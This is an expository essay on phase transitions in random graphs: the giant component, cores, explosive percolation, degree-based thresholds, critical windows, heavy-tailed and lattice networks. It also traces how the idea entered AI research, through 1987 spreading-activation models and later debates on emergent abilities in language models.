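When x is small, the right side is about c²x²/2, which is much smaller than x. At c = 3, for example, if the survival probability were 0.01, a vertex would have only a 0.04 per cent chance of having at least two surviving children. The equation therefore has no small positive solution. As c rises, the right side increases until its curve first touches the line y = x, at c ≈ 3.35 and x ≈ 0.535. A vertex belongs to the 3-core if at least three of its neighbours survive, which has a probability of about 0.27 at that point.

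Pittel and his co-authors admit that this argument has serious gaps. Their proof follows a slower procedure that deletes the edges of one randomly chosen low-degree vertex at a time, and it confirms the numbers. With high probability, there is no 3-core until c reaches about 3.35, and the first one to appear has about 0.27n vertices. In a graph with a million vertices, a single edge, somewhere near the 1,675,000th, creates a 3-core of about 268,000 vertices. By then the giant component holds 96 per cent of the vertices. The 4-core appears at c ≈ 5.14 with 43 per cent of the vertices, and the 5-core at c ≈ 6.81 with 55 per cent.

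*Introduction to graphs* compares the 2-core and the 3-core in an experiment with 50,000 vertices. The 3-core jumps to about 27 per cent, while the 2-core grows from zero even more gradually than the giant component does. The 2-core's share is y(1 − c(1 − y)), where c is the average degree and y is the giant component's share. Just above the threshold this is about 2ε², where ε = c − 1. At c = 1.1 the 2-core's share is 1.7 per cent, compared with 17.6 per cent for the giant component.

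### Either a giant or nothing

The random-cluster model multiplies the probability of each graph in G(n, p) by q to the power of its number of components, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With q = 1 this is the ordinary random graph. With q above 1 the model gives more weight to graphs with many components, and for whole numbers q it is equivalent to the Potts model of magnetism, in which each vertex takes one of q colours.

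Let p = a/n. Here a is no longer the average degree, because the reweighting removes edges. *The Potts and random-cluster models* (2014) puts the threshold at a = q for q up to 2, and for larger q at

a = 2 (q − 1)/(q − 2) · ln(q − 1).

For q = 3 this is 2.77. At that value, the equation for the giant's share has the solution (q − 2)/(q − 1) = 1/2, so the giant component first appears with half of all vertices.

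The colours explain the leap. For q = 3, one can generate the graph by colouring the vertices and then joining each pair of the same colour with probability p. *Limit Theorems and Coexistence Probabilities for the Curie-Weiss Potts Model* (2008) explains that two kinds of colouring have comparable probability at the threshold. In the balanced kind, each colour has a third of the vertices, and the average degree within a colour is 2.77/3 = 0.92, too low for a giant. In the unbalanced kind, one colour has two thirds of the vertices and an average degree of 1.85 within it, enough for a giant containing three quarters of that colour, or half of the graph. Colourings in between are much less likely.

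At the threshold, some graphs have a giant component and the others have only components of logarithmic size. Spencer writes that both outcomes keep a positive probability as n grows, and that no value of p produces a largest component of intermediate size. The window of a in which both occur has width of order 1/n. For a million vertices that is a few millionths, compared with about 0.01 for the Erdős–Rényi window. Spencer's article places this behavior at q between 2 and 3, but *The Random-Cluster Model* states that the transition is first-order exactly when q is above 2.

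The case q = 2 is continuous, but the giant component grows much more steeply than in the ordinary random graph (q = 1). Just above the threshold, its share of the vertices increases roughly as the square root of the distance from the threshold. At 1 per cent above, the share is 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for q = 1.

### Explosive percolation

In 2000, at a workshop at the Fields Institute, Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether an agent could move the threshold by choosing between two random edges at each step, adding one to the graph and discarding the other. Tom Bohman and Alan Frieze soon showed that it could. Their rule takes the first edge if it joins two isolated vertices and otherwise takes the second. They proved that a close variant of this rule produces no giant component at 0.535n edges.

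Béla Bollobás suggested the product rule as the most likely to delay the giant. For each of the two edges, the rule multiplies the sizes of the components the edge would join, then adds the edge with the smaller product. D'Souza and Nagler (2015), in *Explosive Percolation*, give an example in which one edge would join components of 3 and 16 vertices (product 48) and the other would join two components of 2 vertices each (product 4), so the rule adds the second edge. Large components rarely merge under this rule, which counters their tendency to merge in the ordinary process and form the giant.

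In a 2009 *Science* paper, Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Spencer simulated the product rule on graphs of up to about 60 million vertices. The giant appeared at about 0.888n edges, or average degree 1.78. The largest component took at most 2n^(2/3) edges to grow from √n to n/2 vertices. For 60 million vertices that is about 300,000 edges, or half a per cent of n, whereas the same growth in the ordinary process takes more than 0.19n edges, or over 11 million. Since n^(2/3) is a vanishing fraction of n, the largest component's share of the vertices would jump in the limit. They called the effect explosive percolation, and *Critical behavior of two-choice rules* (2023) quotes their claim of "conclusive numerical evidence". Spencer was more careful in his anniversary article, where he noted that there was no proof and estimated the share just above the threshold as "something like 0.6".

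Others found similar behaviour on lattices and in networks with very uneven degrees. Friedman and Landsberg (2009), in *Construction and Analysis of Random Networks with Explosive Percolation*, proposed a mechanism called the "powder keg". Suppose that before the threshold a fixed share of the n vertices is in components of at least k vertices, and that k grows without limit as n does. There are at most n/k such components, so the number of edges needed to merge them is a vanishing fraction of n, and a giant component with a positive share of the vertices appears at once. The mechanism is sound, but no rule that chooses between a fixed number of random edges can produce these conditions.

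### Why the leap cannot happen

Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, were the first to argue that the transition is continuous. They studied a different rule, which picks two pairs of random vertices, takes from each pair the vertex in the smaller component, and joins the two. They argued that this rule holds large components back even more strongly than the product rule, so if its transition was continuous, the product rule's would be too. They found that the giant component's share of the vertices is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.0555, or about 1/18, compared with a power of 1 for the ordinary random graph. Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, objected that the derivation starts by assuming a continuous transition. They described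 it as far from a mathematical proof, although its conclusion was correct.

Their own proof is short and covers every rule that draws a fixed number of random vertices at each step and must join two of them whenever they all lie in different components. For a rule with two candidate edges, and so four random vertices, suppose that the share did jump from practically nothing to δ.

1. Choose a size k and go back δn/(16k) steps from the leap. The edges added since then can have brought in at most δn/2 vertices from components of size k or less. At least δn/2 vertices were therefore already in larger components.
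2. Now suppose that half of these were in components larger than Bk, where B is a large constant. Whenever the four random vertices all fell in separate components of this kind, the rule would have had to merge two of them. There are so few such components that a giant would have formed well before the leap. At least δn/4 vertices were therefore in components with between k and Bk vertices.
3. In each remaining step, a component of that size has a chance of at most 4Bk/n of containing one of the random vertices. Over δn/(16k) steps, a fixed proportion of these components escapes untouched. At the moment of the leap, a share β of all vertices is thus still in components of between k and Bk vertices, and β is the same for every k.
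4. Repeat the argument for k = 1, B, B² and so on. The size ranges do not overlap and each contains at least βn vertices, so after more than 1/β of them the graph would have more than n vertices, which is impossible.

The argument also rules out jumps after the giant has appeared, provided that any two very large components have a reasonable chance of merging at each step, as they do under Achlioptas's rules. It does not settle whether the product rule has a limiting curve like y(c).

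With Riordan and Warnke's constants and a leap to half the vertices, β begins with more than 569,000 zeros after the decimal point, and the contradiction arises only when n is far larger than 1/β. The theorem concerns the limit, so it is compatible with everything that Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer observed, but it shows that their extrapolation was wrong.

Riordan and Warnke also showed that a leap becomes possible if the number of candidate edges grows with n, however slowly. Panagiotou and colleagues proved that leaps occur in a process that picks one end of each edge from all vertices and the other from a restricted set. D'Souza and Nagler describe further examples. A rule by Bohman, Frieze and Nicholas Wormald rejects edges that would make a component larger than a slowly rising cap, and several giant components appear at once and coexist. The Devil's staircase rule has a continuous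 transition followed by infinitely many leaps, the first of them arbitrarily close to the threshold.

### What the simulations could and could not detect

For the product rule, Li, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Explosive Percolation Obeys Standard Finite-Size Scaling in an Event-based Ensemble*, found that the giant's share of the vertices grows as the distance past the threshold raised to a power of about 0.088. If the constant in front is 1, which is only a rough guess, the giant reaches 60 per cent of the vertices just 0.003n edges after the threshold. On a plot of the whole process, this growth looks like a vertical line up to 0.6, the figure that Spencer gave. The ordinary giant has about 1.2 per cent of the vertices at the same distance past its threshold.

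The same rough figures explain why the 2009 test was bound to succeed. The largest component needs about 0.0004n edges to grow to half of the vertices, which is a fixed fraction of n, as it must be in a continuous transition. With 60 million vertices, this is about 23,000 edges, well below the test's limit of 2n^(2/3), which is about 300,000. The number of edges needed would exceed the limit only in graphs of more than about 150 billion vertices, over 2,000 times as many as in the largest simulation.

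A better measure was the largest increase in the largest component's share of all vertices from adding a single edge. The transition is continuous if and only if this increase shrinks to zero as n grows.

| Process | Largest gain from one edge | After a thousandfold increase in n |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, giant component | order n^(−1/3) | a tenth as large |
| Product rule, giant component | order n^(−0.065) | about 64 per cent as large |
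| Bohman–Frieze–Wormald rule, giant component | does not depend on n | unchanged |
| Erdős–Rényi, 3-core | about 0.27 | unchanged |

The decline for the product rule is slow but visible in graphs small enough to simulate, and D'Souza and Nagler report that researchers found it within about two years of the original claim. Fitting the curve itself was less useful. Da Costa and colleagues simulated two billion vertices and could show only that any jump in the curve was smaller than 5 per cent. They lowered this limit to 0.5 per cent by solving a million equations for the infinite graph, but concluded that neither method could settle the question without an analytical argument.

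The histogram of the largest component at the threshold also misled people. For the product rule it has two peaks, as at a first-order transition such as that of the Potts model, where runs with and without a giant coexist. Li and colleagues traced the peaks to differences in the threshold between runs. The threshold varies by about n^(−1/2) edges per vertex, while the transition within a run takes only about n^(−0.74). For a million vertices, that is roughly 1,000 edges for the variation and 36 for the transition. At any fixed number of edges near the threshold, most runs are therefore clearly before or clearly past their transition. When they compared runs at the moment of each run's largest single gain, the two peaks became one and the sizes followed the usual laws of a continuous transition. The upper peak's share of the vertices also falls like n^(−0.044), whereas in the Potts model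 with three colours it stays at one half.

The difference between a jump and a very steep rise may matter little for a particular network. Da Costa and colleagues estimated that under their rule, one edge can still grow the giant component from nothing to about a tenth of the graph when n is 10^18. D'Souza and Nagler point out that the internet, airline networks and social networks are all much smaller than that, so a rule that holds back large clusters would produce large, abrupt changes in them, even though the transition is continuous as n goes to infinity.

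## Does the same transition occur in networks that are not uniformly random?

Many other random networks go through the same kind of transition, but the average degree at which it happens depends on how the edges are spread among the vertices. Close to the threshold, a wide range of these networks behave like the Erdős–Rényi graph, including in the sizes of their individual components. Networks with very large hubs, and networks whose edges join only vertices that are close together in space, behave differently.

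### Following an edge

Suppose a share s_k of the vertices has degree k, and the network is random in every other respect, so that all graphs with those degrees are equally likely. Pick an edge and follow it to the vertex at its end. A vertex with six edges is at the end of six times as many edges as a vertex with one, so the search arrives at a vertex of degree k with probability proportional to k·s_k. It came in along one of that vertex's edges, which leaves k − 1 new ones. The average number of new edges is therefore

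ν = Σ k(k − 1) s_k / Σ k s_k.

A giant component can form if ν is greater than one, which is the same as

Σ k(k − 2) s_k > 0.

Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed proved this criterion in 1995, under conditions on the degrees. A vertex of degree 1 contributes −1, which counts against a giant component, because the search stops there. A vertex of degree 2 contributes 0, because the search arrives by one edge and can continue only along the other. A vertex of degree 3 contributes 3, and one of degree 10 contributes 80.

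In G(n, p) the degrees are Poisson with mean c, and the mean of k² is c² + c. The mean of k(k − 2) is therefore c² + c − 2c = c(c − 1), which is positive exactly when c is greater than one. This calculation can be made into a proof because G(n, p), given its degrees, is equally likely to be any graph with those degrees. Theorems about G(n, p) therefore follow from theorems about random graphs with fixed degrees, as *A new approach to the giant component problem* (2007) points out.

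Written with the average degree c, the number of new edges is

ν = c − 1 + (variance of the degrees)/c.

For Poisson degrees the variance equals c, so ν = c. More unequal degrees lower the threshold. In *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, Newman, Strogatz and Watts consider networks in which the share of vertices with k edges falls by a constant factor each time k increases by one. There ν = 2c, so the giant component appears at average degree 0.5. If every vertex has either one edge or three, the giant component appears at average degree 1.5, when a quarter of the vertices have three.

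The same reasoning gives the size of the giant. Let u be the probability that an edge leads into a part of the network that comes to an end. This happens if all the new edges at its far end do the same, so u is the smallest solution of

u = Σ k s_k u^(k − 1) / Σ k s_k,

and the giant fraction is 1 − Σ s_k u^k. Newman and his co-authors give the example of 1,000 people, of whom 86 know nobody in the group, 150 know one other member, 363 know two, 238 three, 109 four and 54 five. A person has 2.3 acquaintances on average and about 4.5 acquaintances of acquaintances, so ν is about 2. For a large network with these proportions the equations give u ≈ 0.10 and a giant component with about 90 per cent of the people. A uniformly random graph with the same average degree would have 86 per cent.

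### One large hub

The criterion can fail if a few vertices have a large share of the edges. Joos, Perarnau and colleagues (2016), in *How to determine if a random graph with a fixed degree sequence*, describe a network with one hub in which every other vertex has a single edge. If the network has 1,002,001 vertices and the hub has 2,002 edges, ν is almost 4, far above the threshold, but every such network consists of a star of 2,003 vertices and 499,999 separate pairs.

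An edge has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to the hub, where the search finds 2,001 new edges. Every other edge leads to a dead end, so the average of four comes from a single vertex that the search can use only once. Molloy and Reed excluded such cases by requiring the largest degree to stay below about n^(1/4), which is 32 for a million vertices.

Joos and his co-authors replaced the criterion with one that works for almost any list of degrees. They add up k(k − 2) over the vertices, from the lowest degree to the highest, until the sum first becomes positive. The vertex that makes the sum positive and all those after it are the ones that can keep a search growing. A giant component exists if their degrees add up to at least a fixed share of the total degree, not counting vertices of degree 2. In the example only the hub qualifies, with 0.2 per cent of the total degree, and this share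 tends to zero as the network grows. The criterion does not cover networks in which practically every vertex has degree 2. These consist mostly of cycles, and whether one of them is giant remains a matter of chance however large n is.

### Two kinds of vertex

A bipartite graph has two kinds of vertex, and its edges join only vertices of different kinds, as when films are linked to the actors who appear in them. Let the two sides have |E| and |K| vertices, and let each possible edge between them be present with probability p. A vertex on the first side has |K|p neighbours on average, and each of these leads to about |E|p new vertices back on the first side. Two steps of the search therefore multiply the number of vertices by |E||K|p², and a giant component appears when this exceeds one:

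p > 1/√(|E||K|).

A uniformly random bipartite graph with |E| vertices on one side and |K| on the other has about √(|E||K|) edges at the threshold. Newman and his co-authors derived the threshold condition for general degrees, and Blasiak and Durrett, in *Random Oxford Graphs*, proved a version for random bipartite graphs in which every vertex has at least one edge. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) uses the threshold formula to model how a language model learns which properties go with which entities.

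In a random bipartite graph with n vertices on each side, the threshold is p = 1/n, at an average degree of one. *Component behaviour and excess of random bipartite graphs near the critical point* (Do, Erde and colleagues, 2021) shows that just above it there is a single giant component, as in G(n, p). When the sides differ in size, the threshold is at an average degree below one. For 10,000 vertices on one side and a million on the other, it is at 100,000 edges. Vertices on the small side then have ten edges on average and those on the large side 0.1, and the average over all vertices is 0.2. With twice as many edges, the giant component contains 97 per cent of the small side but only 18 per cent of the large one.

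Applying Molloy and Reed's criterion to all the degrees together would put this threshold at about 20,000 edges, a fifth of the true number, because the criterion assumes that well-connected vertices can link to one another, which the bipartite structure forbids. The criterion can err in the opposite direction when vertices link to others of similar degree. Suppose 1 per cent of the vertices have an average degree of 2, the rest have an average degree of 0.5, and no edges run between the groups. Applied to the whole network, the criterion predicts no giant component, but the small group has one containing 0.8 per cent of all vertices.

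*Geodesic Length Distribution in Sparse Network Ensembles* (2021) describes both errors and gives a condition that avoids them. The condition uses a matrix that lists, for each kind of vertex, the average number of neighbours of every kind. In the long run, the search grows at each step by a factor equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the threshold is where this eigenvalue equals one. For the bipartite graph, the eigenvalue is p√(|E||K|).

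### The same critical window

These networks have different thresholds, but much of their behavior at the threshold is the same. Hatami and Molloy, in *The scaling window for a random graph with a given degree sequence*, measure the distance from the threshold by Q = ν − 1. They also use R, the average of (k − 2)² over the vertices that a search reaches by following an edge, where k is a vertex's degree. Reaching a vertex uses up one open edge and adds k − 1 new ones, so the number of open edges changes by k − 2, and R measures how widely this change varies.

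After t steps, the trend has changed the number of open edges by about Qt, and chance has changed it by about √(Rt). The search also uses up high-degree vertices early, which reduces the number of open edges by an amount of order Rt²/n. This reduction is similar in size to the chance effect when t is of order n^(2/3) R^(−1/3), and the trend matches both at that t when Q is of order n^(−1/3) R^(2/3). Hatami and Molloy proved that the first quantity is the order of the largest component's size at the threshold, and the second is the order of the window's width.

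For Poisson degrees at c = 1, R is 1 and both formulas reduce to those for the Erdős–Rényi graph, with the exponent 1/3 for the width. The orders of magnitude match the Erdős–Rényi ones whenever the sum of the cubes of the degrees is at most a constant multiple of n. Hatami and Molloy require that no degree exceed (nR)^(1/3)/ln n, so that no single vertex determines R on its own, and that a fixed share of the vertices have a degree other than 2.

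Hubs within this limit make the largest component smaller and the window wider. If one vertex in 15,876 has 127 edges and the rest have one, the network is exactly at its threshold and R is 125. For a billion vertices, Hatami and Molloy's formulas give a largest component about a fifth as large as in the Erdős–Rényi graph and a window 25 times as wide.

In *Scaling limits of random graph models at criticality*, Bhamidi, Broutin, Sen and Wang proved a closer match for three families of networks:

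- networks with a fixed number of kinds of vertex, where the probability of an edge depends on the kinds it joins;
- networks with prescribed degrees in which each edge is kept at random, provided that high degrees are exponentially rare;
- growth rules that choose between two random edges but treat all components above some fixed size alike, such as Bohman and Frieze's.

In each family, the component sizes divided by n^(2/3) converge to Aldous's excursion lengths, and distances within the largest components are of order n^(1/3), with only constant factors differing between families. For example, if every vertex has r edges and each edge is kept with probability p, the threshold is p = 1/(r − 1), which is also Flory and Stockmayer's gel point. For r = 3, the largest components are 1.65 times as large as those of the Erdős–Rényi graph at the corresponding point in its critical window.

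The proof requires a network to meet three conditions. Just before the window, the mean component size must grow in inverse proportion to the distance from the threshold. Inside the window, components must merge at a rate close to the product of their sizes, or of some other measure such as their number of free edge ends. When the window begins, no component may be too large or too extended. The product rule of explosive percolation, whose giant component grows as the 0.088 power of the distance above the threshold, is outside this class.

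### Heavy tails

In many models of real networks, the share of vertices with degree k falls like k^(−τ). A smaller τ gives more hubs, and the largest degree among n vertices is of order n^(1/(τ − 1)).

If τ is above 4, the sum of the cubes of the degrees stays proportional to n and the usual exponents apply. If τ is between 3 and 4, the cubes of the largest degrees dominate the sum, and R grows like n^((4 − τ)/(τ − 1)). The formulas above then give a largest component of order n^((τ − 2)/(τ − 1)) and a window of width n^(−(τ − 3)/(τ − 1)). The largest degrees slightly exceed Hatami and Molloy's limit, so their theorem does not cover this case, but they report that Remco van der Hofstad proved the same exponents for a closely related model. With τ = 3.5 and a billion vertices, the largest component at the threshold is of order 250,000, compared with a million when τ is above 4, and the window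 is about 16 times as wide.

The giant component also starts more gently. In the Erdős–Rényi graph, the equation for the probability x that an edge leads to the giant has a correction term proportional to x², which makes x proportional to the distance ε above the threshold. With τ between 3 and 4, the correction is proportional to x^(τ − 2), and x is proportional to ε^(1/(τ − 3)). At τ = 3.5, x is proportional to ε², so the giant's share grows from zero with an initial slope of zero, and doubling the distance from the threshold quadruples it.

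When τ is between 2 and 3, the average degree is finite but the variance of the degrees is infinite, and so is ν. If each edge is kept with probability p, the threshold 1/ν is zero, so a giant component remains for any fixed p above zero. For small p, its share of the vertices is proportional to p^(1/(3 − τ)). This is p² for τ = 2.5, so halving the number of edges reduces the giant component to about a quarter of its size, and there is no point at which it suddenly appears. A finite network does have a threshold, because its largest degree is finite, but at τ = 2.5 this threshold shrinks like n^(−1/3) as the number of vertices n grows.

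Joos and his co-authors cite exponents of 2.15 to 2.2 for the World Wide Web and 2.3 for the network of film actors. If those figures are right, both networks belong to the class with no sudden onset.

### Lattices

On a lattice, each vertex can link only to its nearest neighbours. On the square grid, each vertex has four, so a search that arrives along one edge has three new edges to try, which predicts a threshold of p = 1/3. Harry Kesten proved in 1980 that the threshold is 1/2. Many edges on the grid lead back to vertices the search has already found, because the number of vertices within t steps grows only like t². In a random graph above the threshold, that number grows exponentially until the search has found a sizeable share of the graph.

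The infinite cluster also grows differently just above the threshold. At p_c + x, for small x, its share of the vertices is proportional to x^β. The Erdős–Rényi graph has β = 1. In two dimensions β is 5/36, or about 0.14, so the share rises far more steeply. At x = 0.01, x^β is about 0.53 in two dimensions, compared with 0.01 in the Erdős–Rényi graph. Spencer reports that β is known to equal 1 for lattices of 19 or more dimensions, where paths that separate rarely meet again. Physicists call this mean-field behaviour.

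### When the Erdős–Rényi picture applies

The transition is clear only in networks with many vertices. Blasiak and Durrett studied graphs that link the chromosomes of two species wherever they share matching genetic material. The graph for elephants and humans has 49 vertices and 44 edges. Two steps of a search multiply the number of vertices by 1.7, above the threshold of 1, and the branching process predicts a giant component with about 16 elephant and 13 human chromosomes. The largest component has 19 elephant and 13 human chromosomes, but Blasiak and Durrett say a giant component is hard to recognise in so small a graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 49 vertices, the critical window from λ = −4 to 4 would cover average degrees from zero to 2.1.

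The links must also be roughly independent of one another. Newman and his co-authors compared four real collaboration networks with random bipartite graphs that had the same degrees. For company directors, the random graph predicted almost exactly how often two people with a colleague in common are colleagues themselves. For film actors and scientists, the real figure was about twice the prediction. Physicists had 9.3 co-authors on average instead of the predicted 16.7, probably because they often write with the same people again. Repeated links use up edges that would otherwise lead to new vertices.

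For the same transition to occur, a small group of hubs must not dominate the network. A simple test is whether the sum of the cubes of the degrees, divided by n, keeps rising as the network grows. If it does, the onset will be more gradual than the Erdős–Rényi graph suggests, or there may be no threshold at all. Finally, geometry must not confine the links to near neighbours. If the number of vertices within t steps grows only like a power of t, as on the grid, the threshold estimated by counting new edges will be too low.

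## How did the giant component enter discussions of AI, and is it the standard picture there?

The giant component entered AI research in 1987, when many AI programs stored knowledge as a network of linked concepts and a random graph could directly model a program's memory. It is not the standard picture in recent writing on sudden jumps in AI ability, which mostly starts from other images and from a physicist's essay, *More Is Different*. However, the most prominent paper on such jumps cites the 1987 research for the term "phase transition".

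### Memory as a network

Spreading activation is a way of searching a network whose nodes stand for concepts, memories or possible actions. The program activates one node, the source. Each active node passes some of its activity along its links, and the nodes that end up most active count as the most closely related to the source. M. Ross Quillian introduced the method to computing in 1968. The psychologist John Anderson later built it into ACT*, a theory of human thought in which learning can add new links between memories.

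Researchers usually ran such programs on small networks and assumed that large ones would behave the same way. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, disputed this in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987). The assumption holds only if each node is affected by just nearby nodes and recent events. Huberman and Hogg called this range of influence the event horizon and predicted that it grows explosively in a large network when the number of links passes a threshold.

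Their theory has two more parameters. At each step a node loses a fraction γ of its activity and sends out α times its activity, divided among its neighbours. The total activity is therefore multiplied by 1 − γ + α at each step, before the source adds more. If α is below γ, the total settles at a fixed level. If α is above γ, it grows without limit. This gives three regimes:

| Regime | Total activity | Reach |
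|---|---|---|
| α below γ | settles | stays near the source |
| α above γ, few links | keeps growing | stays near the source |
| α above γ, enough links | keeps growing | spreads through the network |

Only the step from the second regime to the third is a matter of connectivity, as in the giant component.

### A test with 100 nodes

In May 1987, Shrager, Hogg and Huberman reported a test of the prediction in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*. They ran 25 trials for each setting. In each trial, they placed links at random among 100 nodes, made one node a constant source of activity, and let the activity spread until total activity settled or reached a fixed bound.

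In two of their four experiments, Shrager and his co-authors set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.4 and raised the number of links from 20 to 100, which increased the average degree from 0.4 to 2. The average share of active nodes rose gradually, with no visible jump, as they had expected in such a small network. To find the threshold, they divided the standard deviation of the active share by its mean. This ratio peaked at about 50 links, where the average degree is one.

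The theory of random graphs explains the peak. Suppose the activity reaches every node connected to the source, so that the active share is the share of nodes in the source's component. In a very large graph below the threshold, the branching process then gives a relative fluctuation of

√(c/(1 − c)),

which is 0.8 at 20 links (c = 0.4) and 2 at 40 links (c = 0.8). Above the threshold, the activity reaches a share y of the nodes with probability y and almost none otherwise, which gives

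√((1 − y)/y),

or 1.5 at 60 links and 0.5 at 100. Both expressions grow without limit as c approaches one. In a graph of 100 nodes the peak is finite, but it is still the clearest sign of the threshold.

The theory also explains why the average rose so gently. With 100 nodes, one unit of λ is about 11 links, so the experiment ran from λ = −2.8 to λ = 4.6, almost entirely inside the critical window.

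In the other two experiments, Shrager and his co-authors fixed the number of links and raised α from 0.4 to 0.6 while lowering γ from 0.6 to 0.4. Total activity rose sharply when α passed γ, and the network took longest to settle near that point. Above it, the average total levelled off below the bound of 100, at about 30 with 20 links and about 75 with 70 links. They attributed the difference to the larger number of connected nodes with 70 links.

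A short calculation supports this. A source with no links cannot pass its activity to a neighbour and get some of it back, so its activity settles whatever the value of α. The chance that the source has at least one link is 33 per cent when the graph has 20 links and 76 per cent when it has 70. If activity reached the bound of 100 in every trial where the source had a link, the averages would be a little above 33 and 76, close to the reported figures. This second transition therefore doesn't depend on a giant component, because a single link is enough for a feedback loop in which gains exceed losses.

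Shrager and his co-authors concluded that "abrupt transitions can be expected" where researchers had generally assumed fairly smooth changes in performance. Their experiments support a narrower claim, since they measured how far activity spread, not how well a program retrieved memories or solved problems. Spreading activation is useful because it picks out a few relevant nodes, so a program whose activity suddenly reaches a fixed share of its memory might well perform worse.

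*Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) reviews a group of closely related papers from this line of research. Besides activation networks, the papers covered heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to decide which possibilities to explore. In both, certain parameter values for the network produced the diverging quantities that physicists associate with phase transitions.

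### Thresholds for hard problems

By 1991 random graphs had a second use in AI, as a source of difficult problems. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, by Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, studied NP-complete problems, for which no known method is fast in every case. Many of these problems are nevertheless easy in typical cases, and the paper investigated where the hard cases lie.

One of their problems was to find a Hamilton circuit, a closed route along the edges of a graph that visits every node exactly once. They generated 20 random graphs at each setting and measured the share that had a circuit and the number of steps a search program needed to find one. The share went from almost 0 to almost 1 near an average degree of

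ln N + ln ln N,

where N is the number of nodes, as theory predicts. The search was slowest around the point where the share fell to nearly zero. With few edges, the program quickly ran out of possible routes. With many edges, there were so many circuits that it soon found one. In between, it met large numbers of routes that were almost circuits and followed them nearly to the end before failing.

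They found the same pattern when colouring graphs so that linked nodes have different colours. For three colours, once they had removed the nodes that posed no difficulty, the hard cases had an average degree of about 5.4. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest round trip through a set of cities, the difficulty depended on how much the costs of the links varied, not on the number of links.

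Cheeseman and his co-authors mention the giant component as a well-studied example of a transition, in which the largest connected part of a random graph grows very rapidly near the critical connectivity. But the hard problems they study do not occur at this transition. For 100 nodes, the formula for the Hamilton circuit threshold gives an average degree of 6.1, by which point the giant component contains more than 99 per cent of the nodes. That threshold also rises with the number of nodes, whereas the giant component always appears at an average degree of one.

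Their transition is a property of the problem rather than the program that solves it. The search is hardest near the threshold, so adding edges makes it first harder and then easier. This differs from an ability that appears at some scale and stays.

### Buttons and threads

The biologist Stuart Kauffman made the giant component familiar outside mathematics. In his illustration, 10,000 buttons lie on a floor, and someone ties random pairs together with thread. At first, picking up a button lifts only a few others. Once there are more than half as many threads as buttons, picking one up may lift a large part of the collection.

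Bolognesi (2011), in *Giant Component in Random Graph*, explains that the transition plays a crucial role in the theory of autocatalytic networks, which are sets of chemicals that help produce one another. The theory treats life as something that organises itself once a chemical system is sufficiently connected. Bolognesi traces this idea to *At Home in the Universe* (1995) by Kauffman, who was interested in the origin of life. Bolognesi adds that people often mention the giant component as an example of emergence, but does not discuss AI in this account.

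Prospect's *Simplicity and the origin of life* describes the button network as switching very quickly from a dull state to a stable one with much more structure and little scope for further change. This exaggerates the speed. With 10,000 buttons, it takes another 5,000 threads after the threshold for the giant component to include 80 per cent of the buttons.

Prospect also suggests that readers try the experiment with about 50 buttons. That is about as many nodes as in the graph of elephant and human chromosomes, and too few for a clear threshold, so readers would see clusters merge at a different point in each attempt.

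Wolfram's interactive demonstration *Connectivity-Based Phase Transition* contains a related mistake. It describes separate nodes joining into a single cluster containing every node when there are half as many edges as nodes, but only a giant component appears at that point. With 50 nodes, the graph becomes connected at about 98 edges, not 25.

### From "More Is Different" to emergent abilities

The physicist Philip Anderson, who had no part in the theory of memory above, published *More Is Different* in 1972. He argued that a large collection of parts can have properties that the individual parts lack. The essay's subtitle refers to broken symmetry and the hierarchy of the sciences, not to connectivity.

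Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a blog post dated 11 January of that year, brought the essay into the debate on machine learning (ML). Jacob Steinhardt defines emergence as a qualitative change that results from an increase in quantity, and keeps "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp. He gives five illustrations:

- uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction if there is enough of it, packed densely enough;
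- DNA, which can store a genome because the molecule is large;
- water, which is wet only when many molecules interact;
- traffic, which jams when there are too many cars;
- specialisation, which needs a large population.

He calls uranium a sharp transition and specialisation a more gradual one. His water example concerns wetness, not freezing or boiling.

Steinhardt adds more than a dozen examples in an appendix, *More Is Different in Other Domains*, including the feet of geckos, ant colonies, transistors and cities. Neither post mentions a random graph. The closest example is the internet, but Steinhardt describes it growing from a few hundred hosts to a billion, which is a change in the number of nodes, not links per node.

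Steinhardt concedes that his four historical cases from machine learning are a small basis for prediction, and writes that looking at other sciences changed his views about as much as those cases did. The choice of examples therefore matters, because a list of sharp transitions would suggest a different future from a list of gradual ones. His examples include both.

Of his examples, uranium is closest to the giant component. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that may split others, and the reaction sustains itself if each split causes more than one other on average. The search through a random graph follows the same branching process, but only until it runs short of new nodes. A chain reaction is closer to the feedback loop in Shrager's last two experiments than to the giant component.

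The term "phase transition" entered the debate on language models from another source. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They adapt their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and trace it to Anderson. Typically, they write, a model does no better than chance until its scale reaches some threshold, and much better after that. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until it had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Wei and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, and cite Huberman and Hogg (1987) for the term.

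Apart from the citation, their main text does not discuss the network theory or random graphs. The possible explanations they suggest include that reasoning in several steps may need a minimum number of layers, that larger models can memorise more facts, and that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. None involves connections between skills. The closest they come is a proposal for future research to build an artificial task out of several smaller ones and test whether improvements in the parts produce a sudden success on the whole.

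Wei and colleagues also use the term differently. They take from Huberman and Hogg the idea of a dramatic change that studying smaller systems would not have revealed, and say that they cannot predict from their analyses the scale at which an ability appears. But Huberman and Hogg predicted where the change would come, and Shrager and his co-authors found it near that point in a network of only 100 nodes.

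### Is it the standard picture?

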